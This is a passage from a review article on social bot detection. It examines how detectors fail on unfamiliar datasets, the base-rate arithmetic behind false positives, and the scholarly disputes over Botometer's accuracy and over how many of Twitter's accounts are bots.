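| rtbust-2019 | Accounts that reposted Italian tweets | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| gilani-2017 | Accounts sampled from Twitter's live stream | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Detectors performed relatively well on three datasets they were not trained on, which Hays and colleagues attribute to shared data and similar collection methods. That explanation is convincing for the two cresci datasets, since the same team built both and both contain the same purchased fake followers. It is less convincing for midterm-2018. Hays and colleagues attribute that dataset to the same research group, but it came from the team that built BotometerLite, so its score of 0.77 may reflect a real ability to detect bots in unfamiliar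 data.

The forests also made different kinds of errors. The published figures for yang-2013 imply that the forest caught nearly all the bots but also flagged about three-quarters of the 10,000 humans. On rtbust-2019, they imply that it found only about a fifth of the bots. A researcher could not correct for these errors by assuming that a detector always overcounts or always undercounts, and could not tell which had happened without labels for the new accounts.

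The lowest score is for gilani-2017, which was sampled from Twitter's live stream and is probably the dataset in the table most like the ordinary traffic that detectors handle in practice.

### Why more datasets of the same kind don't help

The obvious remedy is to collect more datasets until they cover every type of bot. Botometer's specialist forests rely on a similar assumption, that bots fall into a few types and that bots of the same type look alike across datasets. Hays and colleagues tested this by training small decision trees to guess which dataset a bot of a given type had come from. If spam bots were much the same everywhere, the trees should have failed.

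A decision tree with four questions could identify which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. A single question distinguished two collections of purchased fake followers with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Some of the differences were trivial. One group of spammers tweeted mostly in Italian, while another had liked several tweets and the rest had not. A tree could also assign human accounts to one of six datasets with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing.

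Each dataset therefore covers only a small part of all accounts. A detector trained on purchased followers that never post and political bots that post 300 times a day may learn to flag accounts at both extremes. If a new campaign's bots post five times a day, the detector may miss them, because all its training examples in that range are human. Adding more silent followers to the training data would not help, and examples from the new campaign, which would help, are available only after someone has found it by other means.

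A random sample of all accounts, with trustworthy labels, would be much more useful, and platforms are in the best position to provide one. Hays and colleagues ask platforms to do so. They also ask researchers to explain how they sampled and labelled their accounts, and to try a few simple rules on any dataset before trusting a complicated model's score on it.

### The reply from researchers who built the datasets and tools

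Cresci and colleagues published a first response in March 2023 and a longer one in 2025. They have a stake, because Cresci's team built the two cresci datasets, and Yang and Menczer, who joined for the later version, helped build Botometer. They also know the data well. In the first response, they identified the disaster project that the earthquake accounts came from, which Hays and colleagues had misidentified in an earlier draft and then corrected.

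Their main objection is that the simple rules use information tied to how researchers collected the accounts. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, which means that a model benefits in testing from information it won't have in real use. Nobody trying to identify an unknown account knows which study it would have belonged to. Cresci and colleagues make the same point about verified status in TwiBot-20, because verification helped determine how the accounts were selected and labelled.

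This is a good argument against using the rules as detectors, but Hays and colleagues had explicitly said the rules were not meant for that. The argument does not make the benchmark scores more trustworthy. The word "earthquake" is in the tweets, so a neural network that reads them can learn it as easily as a decision tree can, and a near-perfect score does not show whether it has.

Cresci and colleagues assume that the more complex detectors rely mostly on features with some real bearing on automation. Later work gives reason to doubt this when easier clues are available. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) planted misleading clues in the training data. In one version, the bots in the training set wrote cheerful posts and the humans wrote negative ones, and the test set had the reverse. A text classifier's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.29 on cresci-2017 and from 0.68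 to 0.05 on TwiBot-20, where it had learned the false clue almost perfectly and so got nearly every account wrong. Even when mood was unrelated to the label in the test set, accuracy on cresci-2017 fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Accuracy fell nearly as much for detectors that also used the network of connections. The planted clues were much stronger than most natural ones, so the experiment shows that detectors readily learn shortcuts, but not how much existing detectors depend on them.

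The second objection is that the comparison is unfair, because each tree is specialised for one dataset while general-purpose tools have to work on many. A tree that matches such a tool on its own dataset is therefore not necessarily as good overall. This is true, and it means we can't claim that one question is as good as Botometer. But many of the published scores also came from models trained on the same dataset they were tested on. TwiBot-20, for example, has a fixed split into training and test accounts, which Hays and colleagues kept so that their result would be comparable with earlier ones.

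The fairness objection doesn't apply to the transfer tests either, since they don't compare trees with anything. Their weakness is that they used a forest with four features, while Botometer has more than a thousand, and richer features might transfer better. Hays and colleagues thought it implausible that more complex models would transfer better on the same data, but they did not test Botometer itself on a dataset it was not trained on.

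The third objection is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, but drew conclusions about bot detection as a whole. Unsupervised detectors need no labels and look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike, for example by reposting at the same moments. The transfer tests didn't include these methods, so the objection rightly narrows the conclusion. It doesn't weaken the conclusion for supervised detectors, which include Botometer and most of the other tools researchers have used. Cresci and colleagues themselves say they generally agree with that conclusion.

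They also reject the idea that careless collection is to blame. Bots come in botnets, groups that one operator creates and runs for one purpose, so the bots that researchers catch will always share odd traits. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because their operators are hiding them. This is a reasonable defence of the people who built the datasets, but for anyone using a detector it is worse news than the original criticism, because it means better collection can't fully solve the problem. It also explains only why the bots are peculiar, not why the human accounts in cresci-2017 were people who had tweeted about earthquakes.

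The remaining complaints are that the datasets are old and the findings are not new. The eleven datasets date from 2011 to 2020. Cresci and colleagues cite TwiBot-20 as a more recent one, but Hays and colleagues included it, and the forest's balanced accuracy on it was 0.55. On novelty, researchers had known for years that supervised detectors transfer badly. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) credits the study behind cresci-2017 with first showing how sharply older classifiers declined on bots designed to look human. Hays and colleagues cite some of the earlier warnings and add an explanation, and whether they gave enough credit does not affect whether that explanation is correct.

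Cresci and colleagues argue more convincingly that an unreliable general detector doesn't make all bot research useless. Platforms have removed some accounts after researchers reported them, and have independently removed others that studies had already linked to bot activity. A detector that fits one campaign can expose that campaign, but people go wrong when they apply it to a different population and treat its scores as measurements.

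### Newer benchmarks with older labels

TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, far more than the datasets in the table and too many to check by hand. *TwiBot-22* (2022) reports that panels of five experts labelled 1,000 randomly chosen accounts. For the rest, the researchers combined the outputs of eight handwritten rules and seven existing bot detectors, after discarding each detector's least certain 40%. They then trained another classifier to produce the final labels. A high score on TwiBot-22 therefore partly reflects agreement with earlier detectors. If those detectors all miss some kind of bot, the labels probably miss it too, and a new detector that caught it would score lower.

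Other recent work reuses old labels. *DualDet* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 124,802 users that covers both political stance and automation. Experts labelled the stances of 22,906 users and agreed closely, but the bot labels come from earlier data. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) tests a new detector on 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans from datasets that go back to 2018–2020. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) trains its detectors on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and the 2011 decoy data, but tests them on new bots.

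These datasets describe Twitter before it became X, so some of what a detector learns from them is out of date. A verified badge used to mean that Twitter had checked the user's identity, but X now sells it by subscription, so the rule that did well on TwiBot-20 would work poorly today. The bots have changed too. Qiao and colleagues compared bot posts in four datasets and found that those in the cresci datasets were fairly calm, those in TwiBot-20 were more often hostile, and those in Fox-2023, a collection of bots that use language models, were the most emotional and aggressive. A detector that had learned to associate calm, repetitive posts with bots would work poorly on the newer ones.

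Since X ended free API access in 2023, researchers have had trouble collecting replacement data. Cresci and colleagues note that bot operators don't need the API because they can manage accounts through ordinary phones. The change has therefore mostly hurt the people trying to detect bots.

### Training detectors for unfamiliar accounts

Several groups now build detectors to work on data they haven't seen. Zheng and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy lost to their planted clues by having a language model rewrite the training posts. For example, the model changed a post's mood but kept its meaning, so that mood no longer predicted the label. The best version raised accuracy on the reversed test from 0.29 to 0.69 on cresci-2017 and from 0.05 to 0.42 on TwiBot-20. Both are still well below the 0.88 and 0.68 that the classifier reached without a planted clue. The rewriting prompt also has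 to specify which clue to change, and in a real dataset the clue may have gone unnoticed.

In a more realistic test, Qiao and colleagues trained their text-based detector on 13 datasets, the latest from 2019, and tested it on two newer ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023. To discourage the detector from relying on clues about which dataset an account came from, they used a second network to predict the dataset and adjusted the detector to make that prediction harder. They also trained the detector to represent bots from different datasets as similar to each other and unlike humans.

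| Detector | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 96.4% |
| Full method without the two extra objectives | 77.1% | 93.7% |
| Neural network using profile data | 71.3% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa, a small language model, using posts | 52.7% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted without training | 57.4% | 80.0% |

Labelling every account in TwiBot-20 a bot would be right about 56% of the time, so two of the rival methods learned almost nothing useful about it. The profile-based network did fairly well on TwiBot-20 but was close to chance on Fox-2023, and RoBERTa did the opposite. Only the full method and the version without its two extra objectives did well on both datasets, which is a real improvement on the 2023 results.

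The two objectives that discourage reliance on dataset-specific clues add less than three points of accuracy on each dataset. Most of the advantage seems to come from the rest of the design, such as the post summaries and fine-tuning.

The new detector's 79.8% accuracy on TwiBot-20 is also below the 82% that Hays and colleagues reached there using only whether an account was verified, though their rule was trained on that dataset. Some of the new detector's success may even come from the same rule. Its training data include celebrity-2019, a set of verified celebrities labelled human, so it could have learned that verified accounts are human, which is true by definition in TwiBot-20. The version of ChatGPT that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on TwiBot-20 accounts was right 90% of the time, so a detector still seems to lose about ten points when it isn't trained on examples from the dataset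 it is tested on.

The 96.4% on Fox-2023 is probably less impressive than it looks. Those bots come from one botnet, and bots with the same operator tend to behave alike, so a detector could find them all and still miss bots run by someone else.

Missing information also lowers accuracy. When Qiao and colleagues hid a fifth of the available profile fields at random, accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell to 74.1%, and with three-fifths hidden it fell to 63.7%. Adding the network of connections did not help. Five graph neural networks that started from the detector's representations of accounts reached between 79.1% and 79.6% on TwiBot-20, slightly less than the detector alone. Without those representations, the same networks averaged between 56% and 70%, and their accuracy varied widely between runs.

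Graph-based detectors seem to have trouble with unfamiliar accounts even within a single dataset. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divides the MGTAB dataset into ten communities of closely connected accounts and reports that detectors trained on labels from some communities did poorly on others. Training the model first on tasks that need no labels improved the results, presumably because it learned patterns common to all the communities.

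*BotTrans* (2025) instead trains the detector on several labelled networks and also gives it the unlabelled network it will have to judge. This suits a researcher who has already collected all the accounts in a study, but not a public tool that must judge any account a user enters.

### Other platforms and languages

All the datasets so far come from Twitter, and detectors for other platforms are scarcer and less tested. According to Walsh, Schutzman's team expects the problem to be worse on those platforms, partly because images and video are harder to analyse than short texts.

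*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok had no public bot detector in April 2025. Its researchers judged that tools for other platforms were unlikely to transfer, so they used simple counts on an hour's worth of posts collected from TikTok. The five busiest accounts had each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times in that hour, and all of them had default usernames. Another 831 accounts had posted at least ten comments at an average rate of more than one every three seconds, and most of those comments were only emojis. Such counts catch the crudest automation, so they give only a minimum for the number of bots.

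*Bots into the Fediverse* describes a single model that sorts accounts from Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky into four classes with 97.39% accuracy. Mastodon and Bluesky give researchers much more open access to data than Twitter does. The bots in the paper's new dataset had identified themselves as bots, so this accuracy may not hold for bots that pose as people, which are harder to detect. The accompanying *Bot Into The Fediverse Dataset* (2025) covers Mastodon accounts from January and February 2025.

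Researchers have also begun to study bot detection on Reddit. Matyjaszek (2026), in *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level*, labelled about 40,000 comments from Polish communities, 58% of them written by bots, and trained models to judge individual comments. The models' scores cannot be compared with those of the Twitter detectors, which judge whole accounts. A detector trained on these comments would also need recalibrating before use where bots write far fewer than 58% of comments.

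Detectors can also be less accurate on accounts in other languages, even within Twitter. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019) found that tools that were very good at finding English-language bots did worse on Arabic accounts. The researchers had to label 450 accounts by hand to train a model for Arabic. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) reports that few tools exist for Japanese, although researchers can use Botometer's language-independent score.

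Mendoza, Providel and colleagues note in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* that many tools rely on English-language models that nobody has evaluated in Spanish. They built a detector for Spanish, called Botcheck, and trained it on the Spanish-language accounts in TwiBot-20. This solves the language problem, but Botcheck still depends on how TwiBot-20 sampled accounts and automatically labeled verified ones.

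*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attempt to cover several languages and platforms at once, and it classifies messages instead of accounts. It pairs messages by real users with AI-written imitations of those messages. Because both messages in a pair are linked to the same user, a detector is less likely to learn irrelevant differences between the people and the bots. The resulting detector significantly outperformed existing ones on unfamiliar real-world data, but it can recognise bots only by AI-written text, and many bots just repost.

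## How many accounts flagged as bots are really people?

When bots are rare, most of the accounts a detector flags can belong to people, even if it seldom mistakes a person for a bot. Because people far outnumber bots, a detector with a small error rate on people still wrongly flags many of them. Poor accuracy on unfamiliar accounts makes this worse, but a detector that was just as accurate on those accounts would still have the problem.

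### Why precision falls when bots are rare

A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 catches nine bots in ten and wrongly flags one person in twenty. If it is run on 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, it flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 people. So 475 of the 925 flagged accounts, or 51%, are people, and the detector's precision is 49%.

The same steps work for any numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then correctly flagged bots make up *r* × *b* of all accounts and wrongly flagged people make up *f* × (1 − *b*):

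precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table applies this detector to 10,000 accounts with different base rates.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Many test datasets contain roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, so their precision figures are close to the one in the top row. Bots usually make up a much smaller share of the accounts that users of a detector check, as in the lower rows. If 1% of accounts are bots, catching every bot would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 27%.

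### Correcting a count of bots

A researcher who simply reported the flagged share in the 5% example would announce that 9.25% of the accounts were bots, almost double the truth. If the error rates are known, simple algebra can undo this. Specificity, *s*, is the share of humans that the detector correctly passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged share equals *r* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*), and solving for *b* gives:

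base rate = (flagged share + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the correct share of bots. The correction fixes only the total, so the researcher still can't tell which 450 of the 925 flagged accounts are bots.

The estimate also depends heavily on the error rates. Suppose the researcher assumes the detector wrongly flags 5% of people, but in this population it flags 8%. The flagged share is then 12.1%, and the formula gives 8.4% bots instead of the true 5%. If the detector really flags only 2% of people, the formula gives 1.6%. If the flagged share were below 5%, the formula would give a negative share of bots, which would show that the assumed rate was too high.

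Researchers rarely know a detector's error rates for the population they are studying, because published rates come from accounts similar to the training data. Measuring the rates for a new population requires labeling a random sample by hand. If 5% of accounts are bots, a sample of 500 contains about 25 bots, too few to estimate recall (the share of bots the detector catches) precisely. The labels may also be wrong. Varol and colleagues acknowledge that very sophisticated bots can fool human annotators.

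There may be no single false positive rate to measure. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports tests of Botometer on groups of known people in May 2019.

| Group | Share that Botometer classified as bots |
|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | 12% |
| Female directors | 14% |
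| Reuters journalists | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% |

A year earlier, the figure for Congress had been 47%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's team had since added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans. If we took the 0.4% as Botometer's general false positive rate, assumed a recall of 0.90 and applied the formula to dpa, we would conclude that 40% of its staff were bots.

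### Botometer's error rates on easy cases

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's third version on accounts that a person could mostly classify easily. They used five datasets: German members of parliament, members of the US Congress, 935 obvious bots mainly from a public directory, 27 German-language bots, and the accounts labelled by Varol and colleagues' volunteers. After excluding private, deleted and empty accounts, they had 4,134. They requested a score for each account every day for three months in 2019, about 375,000 scores in total.

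Across all the accounts, the AUC was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 that Botometer's developers had reported. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the share of accounts that are bots, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, then applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used. Although this threshold was strict enough to miss 80% of the bots, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

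These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5%. If 5% of accounts were bots instead of 15%, the same error rates would give a precision of 30%. Botometer's Complete Automation Probability, which already assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, did about as badly at a threshold taken from another study, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 29%.

The results were worse for German politicians. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined them with the mostly English-language bots, precision at the 0.76 threshold was 24% and recall was 10%. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for American politicians and the same bots. For German politicians and German bots, Botometer's English-language score, which uses text features, had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the language-independent score.

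Language is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the wrongly flagged German politicians had barely used their accounts, and Botometer has trouble with inactive accounts in any language. If members of Congress were in the training data, as Gallwitz and Kreil suspect, the American result also makes Botometer look more accurate than it is. Botometer's makers also defended it by suggesting that some of the German politicians might really have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 who scored above the threshold and found only one who had, by setting her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically.

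The scores also drifted. Over the three months, 27% of the directory bots scored above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, as did 14% of the bots from Varol and colleagues' dataset, 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Some drift is inevitable because Botometer uses only recent posts and mentions, which change. These percentages also make the scores look less stable from day to day than they are, because they include every account that crossed the threshold even once, whether it hovered around 0.76 or swung from 0.3 to 0.9. Still, a study that scored its accounts on only one day would be hard to repeat.

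Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think that comparing whole distributions of scores, as Botometer's makers recommend, doesn't avoid the problem. Their groups of human accounts contained no bots but had visibly different score distributions, so a researcher could mistake a difference between two kinds of people for a difference in bot activity.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that the fourth version of Botometer, which came out as they were publishing, performed better overall. The accounts in their study can't show by how much, because Yang and colleagues' guide to Botometer lists the study's politicians and bots among the fourth version's training data.

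### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Tests on politicians and self-declared bots can't show how many errors a detector makes in an ordinary study. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore tried to inspect the accounts that published studies had counted as bots. Most researchers would not share their lists, but Adam Dunn's team shared theirs from a study of bots and vaccine-critical posts on Twitter.

Dunn's team scored 5.1 million accounts that posted about vaccines and flagged 197,971 of them (3.9%) as bots, using a threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th flagged account, 132 in all, but 11 no longer existed. They examined the other 121 accounts' posts, timing, posting software and conversations, and tried to establish who ran them. They found no sign of automation in 116. The other five were partly automated, and included a feed of research jobs and a hospital doctor who used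 a scheduling service. None of the five spread vaccine-critical material.

If that sample is representative, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 people, and only about 4% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Its false positive rate, the share of humans it wrongly flagged, was still below 4%. Dunn's team had concluded that bots played only a limited role, so these errors did not overturn its finding. In a study that claimed a large role for bots, false positives could have produced the whole result.

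A study by Keller and Klinger found that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil could not get the study's data, so they collected the followers again in May 2019 and used the same Botometer threshold, 0.76. This time Botometer flagged 51.8% of them. The followers can hardly have changed that much in 20 months, so a change in Botometer seems more likely. They inspected 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts, spread evenly over the range of scores, and judged that none was a bot.

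Two other teams had checked Botometer's verdicts in their own data, and Gallwitz and Kreil cite their results as well.

| Accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Found to be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| People posting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| People posting about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic | 29 | 0 |
| People posting about vaccines during the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

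The mask researchers labelled 500 random accounts and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of the 500, a false positive rate of 5.8%, which is close to the rate in the invented example.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue on theoretical grounds that a researcher can get almost any share of bots between 0% and 100% by moving the threshold, so someone who expects many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. Setting the threshold to minimise errors requires knowing how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. This is a sound objection to raw counts, which most of the studies reported. The share of bots can still be measured, because the correction formula works at any threshold and needs no guess about the base rate, provided that someone has measured the error rates in the population concerned.

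They conclude that social bot research is "fundamentally flawed" and that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues fairly object that this judges a whole field by a single detector, since the test didn't include detectors that look for groups of accounts acting alike. Cresci and colleagues also object that politicians and other public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, don't represent ordinary users. That objection applies to the table of Nobel laureates and journalists, but not to the hand checks, which sampled accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary studies.

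Their more serious objection is about definitions. Botometer's makers count any partly automated account as a bot, and Cresci and colleagues say that Gallwitz and Kreil treated accounts that post news headlines automatically, or that post through other apps, as human. This would inflate the false positives. But it makes little difference in the two samples that Gallwitz and Kreil describe account by account. The 116 vaccine accounts showed no automation. Among the party followers, one local party branch reposted its Facebook and Instagram content, and six people had sent at least one tweet from inside a game. Counting all seven as bots raises precision from 0% to 6%. Cresci and colleagues also criticise the treatment of suspended accounts, but if all 11 missing vaccine accounts had been bots, precision would be only 12%.

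The hand checks also have weaknesses. A good bot might fool the person checking, although Gallwitz and Kreil matched many of the vaccine accounts to real people with jobs and photographs. Finding 0 bots among the 109 accounts checked is also compatible with as many as 3% of the flagged party followers being bots, which would be over 7,000 accounts, so their best guess of zero is too confident. But none of the arguments in the replies raise the estimate of Botometer's precision in these samples close to what the original studies assumed.

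### When two detectors disagree

Bot detectors can classify the same accounts differently, so a researcher without time to check accounts by hand may not be able to rely on a second detector instead. Cresci and colleagues warn of this inconsistency, citing Franziska Martini and colleagues (2021), who compared three bot-detection methods in five political debates.

*Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, used Botometer and then Bot Sentinel to classify accounts. Bot Sentinel could be used only on the 2,661 accounts with enough posts. The two tools agreed on only 62% of these accounts, although they flagged similar shares overall. If the shares were exactly equal, each tool flagged about 500 accounts, or 19% of the 2,661, that the other passed.

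Two detection tools can therefore flag similar numbers of accounts but produce very different lists. The researchers attribute the difference to definitions, since Bot Sentinel looks for disruptive accounts, including trolls that aren't automated. Their main results held up with either set of labels, but the disagreement would be a much bigger problem for anyone acting on individual accounts.

Changing the threshold can also reverse a comparison made with a single detector. Yang and colleagues collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, and about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 the order reversed. Many of the cryptocurrency scores clustered around 0.6, while the Apple tweets had more scores near 1.

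### Were fewer than 5% of Twitter's users bots?

The same difficulties arose in 2022 in a dispute over Elon Musk's agreement to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter had long estimated that fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users were false or spam accounts. Musk rejected the figure and for a while used it as a reason not to complete the purchase.

Twitter based its estimate on human review rather than a classifier. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk sends poop emoji to Twitter CEO*, chief executive Parag Agrawal explained that each quarter the company drew thousands of accounts at random from its daily users, and several people checked each one against Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation. The random sample is a big advantage over most academic work, and the company could see private data that outsiders can't. The estimate still depends on how well the reviewers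 recognise spam. If they caught only half of the spam accounts, the true share could be close to 10%, and Twitter conceded in its filings that the number might be higher than it estimated.

Three choices explain much of the gap between Twitter's figure and the larger ones in circulation.

Yang and Menczer (2022), in *How many bots are on Twitter?*, point out that people use "fake", "spam" and "bot" interchangeably although the terms mean different things. Twitter was counting fake and spam accounts, while most academic detectors look for automated ones.

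The share of accounts that are bots depends on which accounts are counted. Twitter's daily users are accounts that log in on a given day, including people who only read, while researchers mostly see accounts that post. If 30 of 100 daily users post, including all 5 bots, then bots are 5% of daily users and 17% of posting accounts.

Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, shows how much the estimated share of bots depends on the treatment of deleted accounts. He scored accounts from a public archive of tweets with BotometerLite, and 8.6% of those that still existed looked like bots. But 11.3% of all the accounts had disappeared within a year, presumably including some bots that Twitter had caught. Counting all the missing accounts as bots raises the share to about 20%. Scoring every account on its profile at the time it tweeted, which seems the most sensible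 option, gives 16.5%.

Musk's team used Botometer to estimate that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* quotes Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, telling the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything". Botometer estimates automation, not spam, and Musk's team could have reached almost any number by choosing a suitable threshold.

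Other estimates vary for the same reasons. In 2017, Varol and colleagues scored 14 million English-language accounts that had posted more than 200 tweets in all and more than 90 in the previous three months. Using the thresholds that classified their labelled accounts most accurately, they estimated that 9% to 15% were bots, depending on the mix of simple and sophisticated bots in the training data. They thought that even 15% might be too low, because annotators could have mistaken convincing bots for people. False positives, however, raise the estimate. With the error rates in the invented example, a flagged share of about 9% would mean that only 5% were bots. The 15% figure later became the base rate in Botometer's Complete Automation Probability, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used it in their simulation, so several results that appear independent rely on the same uncorrected estimate.

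Ferrara's 2022 survey, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, collected figures from earlier studies that ranged from 9% to 21% and averaged about 12.5%. The average is hard to interpret because the studies measured different things in different populations.

The data-labelling company Surge AI tried a smaller version of Twitter's own method in *How would you measure the prevalence of Spam/Fake accounts on Twitter?* Its moderators reviewed 250 recent followers of Twitter's official account and judged that 6 looked like spam. They judged the same of 5 out of 250 accounts that had tweeted during one particular hour. With samples this small, either result fits a true share of about 1% to 5%. The moderators were also looking for spam, not automation, so they may not have counted many harmless bots.

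Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *BotPercent*, tried to make classifiers better at counting bots. They tested detectors on ten communities in which exactly half of the accounts were bots. Detectors that used profiles or text generally reported too few bots, while those that used the network of connections reported too many. Combining all three kinds and calibrating each one, so that about 70% of accounts with a score of 0.7 would be bots, brought the estimate much closer to 50% in all ten communities.

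They then applied it to the accounts that interacted with Musk's November 2022 poll on whether to reinstate Donald Trump and estimated that 8% to 14% were bots. The calibration depends on labelled accounts from older datasets, and the test communities came from TwiBot-22, whose labels mostly come from earlier detectors. Nobody has labelled a sample of the poll's participants to check the estimate.

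| Estimate | Population | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues, 2017 | Active accounts tweeting in English | Classifier with a threshold | 9–15% |
| Twitter, 2022 | Daily logged-in users | Staff reviewed random samples for spam | Under 5% |
| Varol, 2022 | Accounts in an archive of tweets | BotometerLite | 8.6%, 16.5% or about 20% |
| Musk's team, 2022 | "Visible accounts" | Botometer | 33% |
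| Surge AI, 2022 | Followers of one account; people tweeting in one hour | Moderators reviewed 500 accounts for spam | 2.4%; 2% |
| Tan and colleagues, 2023 | Accounts that interacted with Musk's poll | Several calibrated classifiers | 8–14% |

Yang and Menczer think the argument over whether 5% or 20% of accounts are bots misses the point, because users' experience depends on the topics they follow. They found more automated activity in conversations about cryptocurrencies than in conversations about cats. Tan and colleagues found the highest shares of bots among accounts replying to cryptocurrency celebrities. This uneven spread matters even more for detectors than for users, because a flag may well be right on an account that replies to cryptocurrency celebrities but is probably wrong on a cat lover's account.

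### Who gets flagged by mistake, and what it costs them

Very active people are easily mistaken for bots because high volume is one of the clues that classifiers learn. The mask researchers found that many of the people Botometer flagged were simply prolific tweeters who also talked to other users. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, raised the same concern about its most active sharers. Its researchers checked all 272 profiles with a Botometer score above 0.4 by hand and kept every one in the sample because of the tool's record of false positives. Relying on the scores would have excluded some of the people they wanted to study.

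Botometer also flagged people who hardly tweet, even though it is meant to detect automation. More than a fifth of the party followers whom Gallwitz and Kreil inspected had posted only once. One was a woman whose only post was a 2017 request to Microsoft for help with her account. Botometer's website later added a warning that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate.

Organisations post on a schedule, repeat their own links and send the same content to several platforms. The flagged vaccine accounts included the World Association for Medical Law, a Tanzanian insurance company, a kidney department at the University of Nebraska and a farming newspaper in Wisconsin. Anyone who defines bots to include partly automated accounts might reasonably count some organisations, but these showed no automation.

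The German results suggest that people who post in languages a tool handles badly face a higher risk of being mistaken for bots, even if inactivity accounts for some of the difference. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 215 papers on language models and social media and listed detection across languages among the critical gaps. They also said that research on model safety tends to focus on English-speaking settings and neglect harm to marginalised communities elsewhere.

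Errors in the training labels can cause activists to be misclassified as bots. Political activists on Twitter used "follow trains", in which people agree to follow each other, to build an audience quickly. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, some accounts in Botometer's training data were labelled "bot" because they had apparently taken part in these. A classifier trained on such labels will learn to treat a common form of organising as evidence of automation. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite an experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2021) as evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if it expresses political views they oppose, so annotators' politics may bias their labels.

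Most people whom researchers misclassify as bots never find out. Researchers drop their opinions from the data or, worse, count them as manipulation. The vaccine sample included a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Uganda and a former director at the World Health Organization, all posting under their real names on subjects they knew about. If every account in the sample represents 1,500 others, thousands of health professionals' posts would have been counted as bot posts.

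Botometer has also given people a way to dismiss opponents. Yang and colleagues ask users not to cite its scores to call someone a bot. Yoel Roth, who worked on the problem at Twitter, wrote on the company's blog that he had gone one by one through accounts that others had accused of being bots and found that none was automated or fake. Twitter stood to benefit from that finding, but it also had private data it could use to check the accounts.

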